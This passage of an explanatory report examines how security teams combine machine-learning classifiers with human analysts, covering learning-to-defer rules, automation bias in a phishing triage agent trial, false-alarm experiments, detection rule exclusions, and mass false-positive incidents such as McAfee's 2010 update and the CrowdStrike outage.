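The best rule is to hand over a case when the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the model's. If the model is 90% confident, the case should go to an analyst who is right about such cases 95% of the time, but a case at 60% confidence should stay with the model if the analyst would be right at most 55% of the time. A team can also subtract something from the analyst's chance of being right to account for the analyst's time.

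Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the classifier's list of possible labels. Training rewards the classifier for a high score on the true label of every example. If the expert judged that example correctly, training also rewards a high score on "defer".

Training the classifier and the hand-over rule together helps when the classifier is too simple to learn everything. Suppose analysts judge scripts almost perfectly but struggle with compiled programs. A classifier trained alone would have to fit both and might classify neither well. If it is trained with the hand-over rule, it can specialize in compiled programs while the rule sends scripts to the analysts.

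This requires records of what experts decided on past cases, and no such records exist for an attack that nobody has seen. The rule has to estimate both the model's accuracy and the analyst's from the same features that misled the classifier. (The analyst may also do badly on a new attack.)

Jalalvand and colleagues adapted the idea to SOC alerts, with a hand-over rule that keeps learning from analysts' answers. They simulated 12 weeks in which about 400 alerts arrived each hour and one analyst had 48 minutes an hour to review them. Four classifiers voted on each alert's priority. The simpler rule in the comparison referred an alert to the analyst whenever fewer than three classifiers agreed.

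On UNSW-NB15, the classifiers alone gave 84% of critical alerts the right priority. The agreement rule raised this to 86%. The learned rule processed nearly all the critical alerts and prioritized 98% of those correctly. As it learned, the number of alerts it referred fell from 16 an hour to 10.

The learned rule reached 100% on CIC-IDS2017, but only for the 63% of critical alerts that reached the hand-over step before the analyst's time ran out. The other 37% kept the classifiers' priorities, which were right 62% of the time. Across all critical alerts, the learned rule's figure is about 86%, still much higher than the agreement rule's 60%. However, the simulated analyst always gave the right answer, and the researchers did not hold back any kind of attack to test how the system handled new ones.

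The order of the queue could also make novel attacks harder to catch. The system processed alerts by the priority the classifiers gave them, so a critical alert that they mistook for normal activity would come last. On UNSW-NB15, alerts labelled normal skipped the hand-over step. This did no harm there because the classifiers never labelled an attack normal, but they could easily mislabel a new one.

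*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) has a similar gap. It distributes suspected fraud cases among reviewers with limited time, but reviewers see only the cases that a separate model has already flagged as suspicious. Ndichu and colleagues surveyed alert screening and found that only a small subset of their 87 main studies offered evidence from production or field use, so there is little evidence of how any of these systems would perform in a working SOC.

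### Attacks that look ordinary

Every method above uses the model's features, so whether it can refer a new attack to a human depends on the attack's values for those features. The table applies three of these methods to the laptop model. The first laptop falls between the two training groups, at 60 connections a minute and 40 megabytes an hour. The last belongs to an intruder who has the clerk's password and reads the clerk's email, producing the same 10 connections a minute and 50 megabytes an hour as an ordinary laptop.

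| Laptop | Score | Refer scores from 0.1 to 0.9 | Conformal evaluation, by closeness to the boundary | Distance from known groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two groups | 0.5 | Refers | Refers | Refers |
| Copying out the customer database | 0.000000001 | Accepts | Accepts | Refers |
| Reading email with a stolen password | 0.05 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

A suitable distance measure can send the database theft to an analyst because the theft looks strange, but the use of the stolen password looks ordinary. If an attack and an ordinary session have identical features *x*, any measure of doubt *s*(*x*) has the same value for both. To refer the intruder, the software would also have to refer every ordinary session with the same features. A tool that refers the oddest 2% of items is therefore likely to refer fewer than 2% of attacks like this one, and better calibration or a lower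 threshold for doubt would not change that by much.

Barbero and colleagues describe the same problem in malware, where a new family can look identical to benign apps in the features a model uses. Their example of missing context is a request to read the phone's contacts, which is suspicious from a torch app and normal from a messaging app. A model can't use this difference if its features don't include what the app is for.

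An attack that looks ordinary to one model may look unusual to another that records different features. A login model that records only the hour and the country would not flag an intruder who connects during office hours through a server in the clerk's own country, but one that also tracks clicks and page visits might. The extra features would also make more harmless activity look unusual, and those cases would take up some of the day's 2,000 places.

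## Do human analysts catch what the model misses?

Analysts catch some of a model's mistakes, mainly when they use evidence the model lacked and do not yet know its verdict. In a trial with mistakes planted in an AI agent's verdicts, analysts working without the agent missed 17% of the phishing emails it had labeled harmless, while analysts who could see its verdicts missed 46%.

### People and models on the same 20 programs

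In *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification*, Aonzo, Han and colleagues (2023) tested people and models on the same files. They built an online game in which 38 malware experts and 72 students judged 20 Windows programs, 11 of them malicious. Players began each round with a blank report and could open up to 15 kinds of evidence, most of which used up a point. Some evidence came from the file itself, such as its digital signature, and some came from running the program in a sandbox, such as the servers it contacted and the files it changed. Because opening evidence used up points, the players' choices showed what they relied on.

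The researchers also trained two models, a random forest and a neural network, on 21,944 sandbox reports, half of them from malware. Given all the evidence except antivirus results, the random forest classified 17 of the 20 programs correctly and the neural network 16. The experts averaged 16.1 and the students 13.7. No player got all 20 right, and the five experts with at least ten years' experience made two or three mistakes each.

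The experts and the models made different mistakes, so an expert could catch some of either model's errors, though these totals don't show it. Both models misjudged a piece of adware and a harmless tool that shows what is filling up a disk, and at least 70% of the experts got each of these right. Three other programs fooled most of the experts, and both models got two of those three right. No program fooled both models and most of the experts.

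The likely reason is that the experts and the models used different evidence. Apart from antivirus results, experts most often opened the record of network activity, followed by the processes the program started and the files it touched. The program's resources (icons, menus and other data stored inside the file) influenced both models most, but experts hardly ever opened them. The adware contacted a malicious web address, and every expert who identified the adware had looked at the network activity. Some may have looked the address up online, which the rules allowed, while the models had only the report.

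Aonzo and colleagues then retrained the models on the kinds of evidence experts used most. They replayed rounds by the five best experts, showing the models only what each expert had opened.

| Evidence available | Random forest | Neural network | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' five favourite kinds | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Experts' seven favourite kinds | 5 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

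The models did no better than coin flips, and mostly a little worse. The sample is tiny, though, and coin flips would get five or fewer out of 13 right about 29% of the time. The replay also put the models at a disadvantage, because the researchers substituted the most common value for any evidence an expert had not opened. On the larger set of reports, the same retrained models, given the experts' seven favourite kinds of evidence, still ranked malware above harmless programs at least 95% of the time. So the experts' favourite evidence was good enough for a model that could see all of it, but the models could not reach a verdict from two or three pieces, as the experts usually did.

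The experiment provides little evidence about novel attacks, because the malware came from known families. The closest case was a harmless program that the researchers wrote themselves, so nobody had seen it before. It opened websites when the user pressed certain keys, so it had to intercept keystrokes, as some spyware does. It fooled the random forest and 57% of the experts, but not the neural network. Misleading evidence about new software can therefore lead people and models to the same mistake.

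People also don't always recognize when they may be wrong. The experts made 4.0 mistakes on average and said they were unsure about 3.6 programs, but 49% of them made more mistakes than the number of programs they were unsure about. A rule that sends an analyst's doubtful cases to a senior colleague would therefore miss some errors, as a rule based on a model's doubt does.

### When errors coincide

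How much a reviewer adds depends on how often the reviewer and the model are wrong about the same attack. Suppose the model misses a fraction *m* of attacks and the analyst would miss a fraction *h*. If the analyst looks at everything, the fraction that gets past both is:

both miss = *m* × *h* + ρ × √(*m*(1 − *m*) × *h*(1 − *h*))

Suppose the model and the analyst each miss 20% of attacks. If their errors are uncorrelated, 4% of attacks get past both. At a correlation of 0.5, 12% do. At a correlation of 1, they miss the same attacks, so 20% get through and the analyst catches nothing the model missed.

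Analysts are more likely to miss the same attacks as the model when they rely on the same evidence. Suppose an intruder reads a clerk's email with a stolen password, and the traffic matches an ordinary laptop's in connections and megabytes. An analyst who saw only those two numbers would miss the intruder for the same reason as the model, but one who knew that the clerk was on holiday would not. Because the clerk's whereabouts are unrelated to the traffic, an attack would have to look normal in both respects to get past the model and the analyst.

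Knowledge of the particular network may matter more than general skill. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites a study by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez in which general expertise helped people detect attacks, but knowing the network improved their accuracy more.

Showing analysts the model's verdict can also increase the correlation between their errors and the model's. An analyst who defers to the verdict repeats the model's errors, even with better evidence available.

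### A trial with planted mistakes

The clearest measurement of this effect comes from Microsoft's trial of its own agent. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly divided 167 outside security analysts into three groups. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious.

The 52 analysts in the control group got the emails in random order, with no mention of AI. The 56 in the "aware" group saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, and the emails it judged malicious came first. The 59 in the "blind" group got the emails in that same order but saw no verdicts and did not know that an agent had sorted them.

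The agent had classified all 93 emails in the original collection correctly, so Bono had to plant mistakes. Each queue held one phishing email with a false "not malicious" verdict and a plausible explanation adapted from a harmless email, and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. The other 23 verdicts were right. The aware group learned beforehand that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" ones were correct, which was true of their queues.

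The table shows how often analysts misjudged each kind of email. The last column gives the chance of a gap at least that large if the agent had made no difference.

| Email and agent's verdict | Control group wrong | Aware group wrong | Chance of such a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, agent right | 18% | 12% | 0.367 |
| Harmless, agent right | 35% | 14% | 0.009 |
| Phishing, agent wrongly says "not malicious" | 17% | 46% | 0.001 |
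| Harmless, agent wrongly says "malicious" | 48% | 54% | 0.568 |

In every row, the aware group's answers were closer to the agent's than the control group's were. At these rates, a control analyst would get about eight of the queue's 25 emails wrong and an aware analyst about four. Nearly all the improvement came from harmless emails that control analysts mistook for phishing. The main harm was that aware analysts were nearly three times as likely as control analysts to miss phishing emails that the agent had passed.

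That last result rests on few cases. Each analyst saw one such email, so it compares about 26 misses in one group with nine in the other, spread over ten altered emails. The gap of 29 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true gap could plausibly be from about 12 to 46 points.

The order of the emails may explain part of the difference between the groups. Aware analysts always saw the wrongly passed email among the last 20, surrounded by harmless ones, while control analysts could see it at any point. The blind group, which saw the emails in the same order as the aware group but without the verdicts, could have helped separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono's comparison of the planted mistakes leaves that group out.

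Bono also concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. This is supported by the 53% more time they spent on malicious emails than the control group did. But the 6-point rise in accepted false alarms is too imprecise to settle the question, since a trial of this size could easily have missed a true increase of 20 points.

### Should anyone read the pile marked harmless?

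In practice, Microsoft's agent closes the emails it judges harmless, and analysts review only the rest. The aware group read every email, so Bono calculated the results of automatic closure by combining the analysts' answers on emails the agent judged malicious with the agent's own answers on the others.

The trial's headline figure is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute. This figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that 11.8% of reported emails are malicious. Under those assumptions, an analyst without the agent would read eight or nine emails to reach each phishing email, while one with the agent would read only phishing emails. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to removing the harmless emails and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. The gain falls to 3.1 times if the agent finds only 80% of phishing emails, 80% of its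 malicious verdicts are right, and 20% of reported emails are malicious.

Automatic closure also limits recall. If the agent finds 80% of phishing emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, together they find 70%, compared with 79% in the control group. After adjusting for differences in experience, Bono estimated the loss at 4 points, which was not statistically significant, and concluded that the gain in speed did not reduce protection. But the trial was too small to rule out a loss. One of the trial's aims was to test whether recall would stay within a narrow band of manual work, such as 3 points either way, and the best estimate falls just outside that band.

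Bono also concludes from the 46% that having analysts review emails the agent marked "not malicious" adds little and takes a lot of time, since they tend to agree with the agent anyway. But analysts in the control group, who did not see the agent's verdicts, caught 83% of the same phishing emails. The problem may therefore be showing analysts the verdict before they decide, and a SOC could hide it until then.

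Suppose a company receives 1,000 reported emails with the same mix as the trial's queues. The agent marks 800 as harmless, but 40 of those are phishing. The table quantifies both interpretations by applying the trial's error rates and reading times to those 800 emails.

| What analysts do with the 800 emails | Phishing found, of 40 | Harmless emails judged malicious | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
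| Leave them unread | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read them with the agent's verdict | 22 | 106 | 25 |
| Read them without it | 33 | 266 | 32 |

(The hours treat the published reading times as minutes. The paper labels them as seconds, but they add up to the totals it gives only if an email took about two minutes.)

Analysts who see the verdict find more than half of the missed phishing emails. Hiding the verdict finds 11 more, but adds 160 false alarms and seven hours of work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed phishing email does. Bono paid analysts partly on a score that counted a correctly identified phishing email as worth four harmless ones. At that ratio, leaving the pile unread is better even if analysts' time is free. Reading it without verdicts becomes better than leaving it unread once a missed phishing email does more harm than about eight false alarms, which seems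 likely when one stolen password can open a company's network.

The 83% is open to serious doubt because Bono made the planted mistakes by changing the verdicts on emails that the agent had classified correctly. The control group missed 17% of these emails and 18% of other phishing emails, so the two sets were about equally easy to catch, as one would expect if the agent's errors were random. But real errors aren't random. The agent may miss a phishing email because it looks ordinary, and then more people would probably miss it too. A test on emails that a working agent had actually missed would give a better estimate.

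### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's verdict and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how this bias leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on its incorrect advice. The Microsoft trial found clear signs that people overlooked problems, but no firm evidence about whether they acted on incorrect advice.

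The malware game produced nearly the opposite pattern, with a false alarm misleading people more than a missed detection. The game included a malicious program that no antivirus product appeared to detect and a harmless one that five products flagged. All 28 experts who looked at the antivirus results for the undetected malware still judged it malicious. For the harmless program, 23 of 28 experts judged correctly, but only 20 of 61 students did.

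The difference probably comes from what each group had reason to believe. Malware experts know that antivirus products often miss new files, so an absence of detections tells them little. The analysts in the phishing trial had a written explanation that fitted the email, and they knew that 95% of such verdicts were right. Trusting a source that is right 19 times out of 20 is often sensible, especially under time pressure. It is a poor policy for catching a novel attack, though, because the 95% describes the agent's ordinary work and the attack may be one of the exceptions. (The comparison is loose, since the game tested only one program of each kind.)

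The effort needed to correct a model also affects whether people do it. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. Many SOCs also make disagreeing with the model more work, since an analyst can agree that an alert is harmless with one click but has to write up an escalation.

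Suggested remedies include making people more accountable for their decisions, having them think slowly before accepting a suggestion, and running "reliance drills" that test whether employees notice when a system is wrong. A SOC could run such a drill by mixing known phishing emails in with those marked harmless and counting how many its analysts report. The result would also give the SOC a local version of the 46% figure. Bengio and colleagues caution that what works varies by task and setting, and none of these remedies has been tested in a trial like Microsoft's.

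Long use of a tool may also weaken the skill that makes a reviewer useful. The same report describes a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. That figure may not carry over to security, but a SOC whose analysts only ever confirm verdicts has some reason to worry that their skills will decline.

### Do false alarms make people worse at spotting attacks?

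Most alerts in a SOC are false, and people often claim that reviewing them dulls judgement. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* tested this on 51 people, recruited mostly through university mailing lists and security courses. The participants used a web application called Cry Wolf. Roden and Layman (2020) describe the application and its alerts in *Cry Wolf*.

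Participants decided whether to escalate each of 50 "impossible traveller" alerts. In one, somebody had logged in from Seattle and Moscow within 1.75 hours, with no sign of a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be elsewhere. Participants had a playbook with typical travel times and common innocent explanations. Half the alerts were false for one group, and 43 of the 50 (86%) were false for the other.

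| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Recall (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| Precision (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Time on task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Correct decisions (mean) | 75% | 76% |

The base rate explains the fall in precision, which the paper treats as a loss of human performance. The first group's averages imply that it wrongly escalated about 28% of false alarms. With that error rate and the same 78% recall, a group facing seven real alerts and 43 false ones would have a precision of about 31%, close to the second group's median of 33%. Both groups made the right decision about three times in four, so there is no sign that the extra false alarms worsened people's judgement.

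They did slow people down by about 40%, but whether they also caused more missed attacks is unclear. The difference in recall was not statistically significant, and the second group's figure is based on only seven real alerts per person. One participant in that group reported escalating many more alerts than seemed necessary, to avoid missing a threat.

The session lasted about an hour, far too short to show how months of false alarms affect an analyst. Its 86% share of false alarms is also low for a working SOC. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* cites a phishing experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which detection fell only when 99% of alarms were false. If real attacks have to be that rare before people start to miss them, a test with 86% false alarms does not show how well analysts detect attacks under usual SOC conditions.

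### Help with alerts that are already suspicious

AI assistance looks much better in Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), which compared analysts working with and without an investigation agent from Dropzone AI. The alliance, an industry body, randomly assigned 148 people to the two groups and gave each person two alerts about cloud services. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports that 97% of the assisted group correctly decided whether the first alert needed further action, compared with 68% of the unassisted group. On the second alert, the figures were 85% and 63%. The assisted group was also 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second.

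Dropzone AI, which had an interest in the result, says in *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* that it commissioned the study. Cloud Security Alliance (2025) describes the company as a corporate member that supported the project but had no influence on the content.

The study's design matters more here than its sponsorship. According to the study's description, quoted in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), it covered escalated alerts "where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding". It therefore measures how well people investigate alerts that already look malicious, and has no bearing on attacks that a model has dismissed. The published results also include no test with planted errors, so they cannot show whether analysts would have noticed a wrong answer from the agent.

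Both groups were equally confident, which Virtualization Review treats as a sign that the assisted analysts were not relying too much on the tool. This is weak evidence, because someone who wrongly trusts a tool can feel as confident as someone who has checked its output.

The alliance also found that analysts' work was less thorough on the second alert than on the first, by 29% without the agent and 16% with it, and attributed this to fatigue. Fatigue may be the cause, but the second alert was also of a different kind, and two alerts are too few to tell the explanations apart.

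### Warnings that nobody acted on

An analyst can recognise an attack and still fail to stop it. In November and December 2013, intruders stole personal and financial information on as many as 110 million customers of the American retailer Target, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). Target's security software raised alerts while the intruders were installing their malware. Consumerist's *Senate Report* (2014) quotes the committee's staff as finding that Target "failed to respond to multiple automated warnings", including some about the route the intruders planned to use to take the data out.

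Dice's *Target Bosses Ignored IT Alert of Impending Breach* (2014) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which found that a security team in Bangalore had also noticed the intrusion, documented it and warned the lead team in Minneapolis, which did not react. More alerts followed on 2 December, when the intruders installed another version of the malware, and these also went unheeded. Security staff and investigators told Bloomberg that the detection software had worked beautifully, but none of them could explain the lack of response.

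Target's defence failed at the handoff from the person who recognised the attack to the people with the authority to respond, so neither a better detector nor a sharper first reviewer would have helped. Experiments like the phishing trial don't test this handoff, because they end when the analyst gives a verdict.

Advisen's *Target Missed Chances to Prevent Massive Data Breach* (2014) reports that Target's finance chief, John Mulligan, told the committee the company was asking whether different judgements at the time might have led to different outcomes. The case looks simpler in hindsight than it was, because we now know which alerts were real. The team in Minneapolis had to pick them out from whatever else had arrived that week, and if Target's alerts were like those of most SOCs, nearly all the others were false.

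### Verdicts that outlast the case

Analysts also limit what they will review later. When an analyst judges some activity harmless and adds an exclusion for it to a noisy detection rule, that one judgement keeps alerts of that kind from reaching a person again. The effect is the same as if a model closed those alerts automatically.

Maintainers of the public Sigma rules seldom revisit a decision to exclude activity from a rule. Across the 8,234 changes that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined, maintainers added exclusions 5.4 times as often as they removed them. The imbalance is greater when each rule is counted once. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower in scope than they began and 37 ended up wider. The average number of exclusions per rule rose from less than 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 by 2026, so growth in the number of rules does not explain the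 increase in exclusions.

Of the exclusions that maintainers withdrew, 76% were withdrawn in the first year and almost none after the second. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that this happens because people usually review a rule when it fires. An exclusion stops the rule from firing, which removes the usual prompt to review the exclusion.

Maintainers did not seem to revisit the most important exclusions any sooner than others. In 71 cases, the exclusion applied to the only rule in the collection for an attack technique, and 63 of those exclusions were still in place. The researchers found no significant difference between these and exclusions where other rules covered the same technique, but with only eight withdrawals in the smaller group, they could have missed a moderate difference.

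The researchers used software to identify exclusions, and one researcher checked a sample of 120 changes by hand. About 83% of the changes that the software counted as new exclusions really were, so the totals are approximate. The removal test tends to overstate how often exclusions disappear, so the true share still in force after three years may be higher than the estimated 86.7%.

Maintainers often had good reasons for excluding events. One rule, for example, raised an alert every time Microsoft's antivirus software upgraded itself. The maintainer who excluded those events left a note explaining why, but neither the rule nor the collection's records included any condition for reconsidering the decision. A SOC could address this with little effort by having each exclusion expire on a set date unless somebody renews it.

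## What happens when a tool blocks without review?

Most automatic blocks are correct, but many wrong ones can happen at once. A security vendor gives many customers the same models and rules, so one bad change can quarantine legitimate mail or disable computers at thousands of organisations before anyone can object. In several documented cases, customers alerted the vendor to the problem.

### The same mistake everywhere

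An analyst who reviews 12 alerts an hour can wrongly block at most 12 supplier emails an hour, and each mistake harms one company. A vendor's filter can make the same mistake at every company the supplier writes to.

Suppose a supplier emails 10,000 companies, and each company's analyst has a 1-in-1,000 chance of wrongly blocking the message. About 10 companies lose it, and more than 20 almost never do. If all 10,000 rely on one model with the same error rate, the average is still 10, but usually no company loses the message and one time in 1,000 they all do. For *n* companies, an error rate *p* and a correlation ρ between any two companies' errors, the number of companies that lose the message has this standard deviation:

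√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ))

That is about 3 companies when ρ is 0, 100 when ρ is 0.1 and 316 when ρ is 1. A false-positive rate is an average, so it would be the same in all three cases.

A shared system also lets the vendor undo a mistake for everyone at once, so the harm depends heavily on how soon somebody notices the mistake and whether the affected machines can still receive the correction.

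### McAfee's 2010 update

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released a file of virus definitions called DAT 5958. On computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3, the file caused the antivirus software to misidentify svchost.exe, a program Windows uses to run many of its own services, as a virus called W32/Wecorl.a. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010) warned that machines could stop working when the software tried to clean svchost.exe. Some restarted repeatedly, and some lost their network connection.

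The definition was too loose to distinguish the virus from the real file. Testing should have revealed this, but an engineer had altered the test environment to match a defence customer's computers and nobody had changed it back, according to a presentation by McAfee's chief executive and another engineer (404 Tech Support, 2010).

Krebs on Security (2010) reported that dozens of users had told the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of security problems, about the problem. McAfee could not quickly withdraw the file, because it had already copied it to many servers, and could not quickly warn customers, as 404 Tech Support also reported. Many companies used a central management tool to distribute definitions. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, this tool appears to have spread the bad file faster, and it could not undo the damage because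 affected machines had lost their network connection. McAfee issued a corrected file, but recovery time probably depended more on how fast each company's staff could repair machines by other means.

McAfee said the update affected less than half of 1% of its business customers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*. The number of computers that failed can't be calculated from that percentage. McAfee's chief executive admitted that some outages were lengthy.

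The faulty verdict came from a signature, not a machine-learning model. But the software quarantined the file without human review, and a classifier that did the same would have caused the same damage.

### Mail filters in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft blamed a machine-learning model for two incidents in Exchange Online, its email service for organisations. On 22 April 2025, the model began marking legitimate emails that contained Adobe links as spam, a problem that lasted 50 hours. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* quotes Microsoft's explanation that these emails resembled ones used in spam attacks.

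Less than a day after the earlier incident ended, Exchange Online began sending legitimate mail from Gmail accounts to junk folders. Microsoft gave the same explanation and had reverted to the previous version of the model by 1 May. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam* notes that the company did not disclose how many customers were affected.

The explanation is plausible, since Gmail accounts and Adobe links appear in both spam and legitimate mail. Spammers use them partly because ordinary people do. A small change in the weight a model gives these features can move many legitimate messages across the threshold.

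Administrators reported the Gmail problem on Microsoft's forum. One of them, janakkhadka (2025), wrote in *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish* that the same message had reached one recipient and been quarantined for another. The administrator added that Microsoft's page of known faults had not listed the incident at first. The errors evidently did not affect all customers alike, which may have made it harder to recognise the fault as a central one.

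Hand-written rules have caused similar trouble. On 10 February 2025, the email security company Proofpoint deployed a faulty rule that flagged every incoming email containing a link as phishing. The errors spread because the system also quarantined later emails containing a flagged link. If it acted on the same message more than ten times, it flagged the link's entire domain. Customers reported the surge in quarantined emails.

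At least two such incidents occurred in 2026. Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026) attributes the February incident to an updated link rule meant to catch more sophisticated phishing. In May, a faulty rule caused Abnormal Security, an email security company, to remove legitimate messages. According to Pingoru's *Abnormal Security incident* (2026), the company noticed the increase in false positives itself, and its engineers disabled the rule within an hour.

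| Start | Service | Legitimate mail stopped | Cause | Time until fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | Proofpoint | All incoming mail with links | Rule | 12 hours |
| 22 April 2025 | Exchange Online | Some mail with Adobe links | Machine-learning model | 50 hours |
| 25 April 2025 | Exchange Online | Some mail from Gmail | Machine-learning model | About 6 days |
| 5 February 2026 | Exchange Online | Some mail with links | Rule | 7.5 days |
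| 18 May 2026 | Abnormal Security | Some incoming mail | Rule | 52 minutes |

The times are not strictly comparable, because Abnormal Security's time runs until engineers disabled the rule, while Microsoft's for February 2026 runs until it had released the last quarantined message.

These incidents came to light because they affected many people at once. If a filter blocks one small supplier's emails, the recipients may never know, since people rarely notice the absence of an email they weren't expecting. Public records therefore probably capture correlated errors much better than scattered ones.

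### What the CrowdStrike outage is evidence of

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Falcon, its software for protecting laptops and servers. More than 8 million Windows computers went into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The outage shows what can happen when a vendor sends an inadequately tested change to all its customers at once. It doesn't show how often models are wrong, because no classifier had flagged anything as malicious.

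CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the file as a set of patterns written by the company's engineers, separate from Falcon's machine-learning models. Falcon compares these patterns with activity on the computer. Each pattern of this type had 21 fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed the mismatch, because every earlier pattern, including those used in testing, had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never tried to read the missing value.

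One of the new patterns required a specific value in the 21st field. The software's list had no 21st value, so the software read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. An automatic checker had approved the file because it assumed there would be 21 values.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and corrected it at 05:27 (*Technical Details*, 2024). Only machines that downloaded the file in those 78 minutes were at risk, so it disabled more than 100,000 computers a minute on average. Repairing them took much longer. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that the number of Windows machines running Falcon was about 99% of what it had been before the update.

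The file was meant to detect a newly observed method that attackers were using to control machines they had broken into. CrowdStrike sends out such files several times a day as new techniques appear. Microsoft's faulty link rule of February 2026 also came from an attempt to keep up with attackers. Customers want protection from novel attacks within hours, and the fastest way to provide it is to release a change without first testing it on real machines.

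### How often products block harmless things

Independent laboratories measure a product's everyday errors by testing it on both malicious and harmless items. AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026) ran 16 products against 200 web attacks and 1,000 malware files, and counted false alarms on harmless websites and software. Products that scored the same in every column share a row.

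| Product | Web attacks stopped | False alarms in web test | Malware files stopped | False alarms on non-business software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 100% | 2 | 99.5% | 0–5 |
| Elastic | 100% | 6 | 100% | 31–65 |
| Avast, Norton | 99.5% | 2 | 99.8% | 6–15 |
| ESET | 99.5% | 2 | 99.2% | 16–30 |
| Kaspersky | 99.5% | 3 | 99.6% | 0–5 |
| Microsoft, VIPRE | 99.0% | 0 | 99.3% | 0–5 |
| Cisco | 98.5% | 0 | 99.0% | 16–30 |
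| G Data | 98.5% | 1 | 99.3% | 0–5 |
| CrowdStrike | 98.5% | 2 | 99.7% | 16–30 |
| K7 | 98.5% | 3 | 96.0% | 16–30 |
| Sophos | 98.0% | 1 | 96.6% | 16–30 |
| Trellix | 98.0% | 6 | 97.5% | 31–65 |
| ManageEngine | 98.0% | 16 | 99.6% | 31–65 |
| SenseOn | 95.5% | 1 | 98.2% | 6–15 |

AV-Comparatives' *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026) reports that no product raised a false alarm on common business software, even after the laboratory extended the web test to 400 attacks. SE Labs' *Enterprise Endpoint Security* (2026) found that every product it tested allowed all legitimate applications and websites, though a couple missed one or two targeted attacks each.

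Products with more false alarms did not reliably protect better. Elastic stopped everything but had many false alarms on non-business software, while Bitdefender stopped nearly as much with very few. Within a single product, higher sensitivity usually causes more false alarms. Small gaps in the table mean little, because each of the 200 web attacks counts for half a percentage point. A product that misses 1.5% of such attacks would still stop all 200 about 5% of the time.

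Customers may get different results, because the vendors chose the settings. CrowdStrike used its most aggressive ones, and some business products come with all their protection switched off. The products also combine signatures, models and other methods, so the figures don't measure machine learning alone.

AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) tested 20 consumer products against 10,000 malware files each. The products missed between 2 and 91 files. False alarms ranged from 2 for Kaspersky to 54 for Panda, which also missed 83 malicious files. The laboratory does not say how many clean files it used, so readers cannot calculate false-positive rates or compare them with the one-in-a-million rate that a precise blocker of rare attacks would need.

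The consumer test also shows that products from different brands may not detect threats independently. F-Secure and TotalAV both use an engine made by Avira, and each missed two malicious files and raised 19 false alarms. Avast, AVG and Norton share another engine and also had identical scores. A company that installs two products with the same engine, so that each can catch the other's errors, may gain little by paying for the second.

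These results are weak evidence about novel attacks. The laboratory stopped collecting malware for the consumer test at the start of February and tested fully updated products at the beginning of March, so vendors had about a month to learn about even the newest files. The laboratory also looked for malware that was already widespread.

The false-alarm results are similarly limited, because vendors have a strong incentive to make sure their products recognise popular software, and a company that writes its own programs may see more false alarms. A good score also can't rule out a bad update the following week. McAfee's definitions flagged a file present on every Windows XP computer as malicious. A member of Palo Alto Networks' community team described a more recent case, in which a core file of Microsoft's Edge browser was reclassified as malware overnight. The team member thought a central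 rule had changed and the system had applied it to old records of the file's behaviour without running the file again.

### What a wrong block costs

Wrongly blocked mail does the least damage when the filter keeps it, because it can still be delivered. The harm is then mostly delay, which may be trivial for a newsletter but serious for a bid with a deadline. After an earlier Exchange Online incident involving emails with images, Microsoft automatically released and redelivered more than 99% of the messages, according to SC Media's *Microsoft resolves erroneous tagging of emails as malware*. Sometimes customers have to recover the mail themselves. More than a day after Proofpoint's rule had stopped flagging new messages, *Legitimate emails being marked as phish in Adaptive Email Security* (2025), from Proofpoint-owned Tessian, still advised customers to review and release mail by hand.

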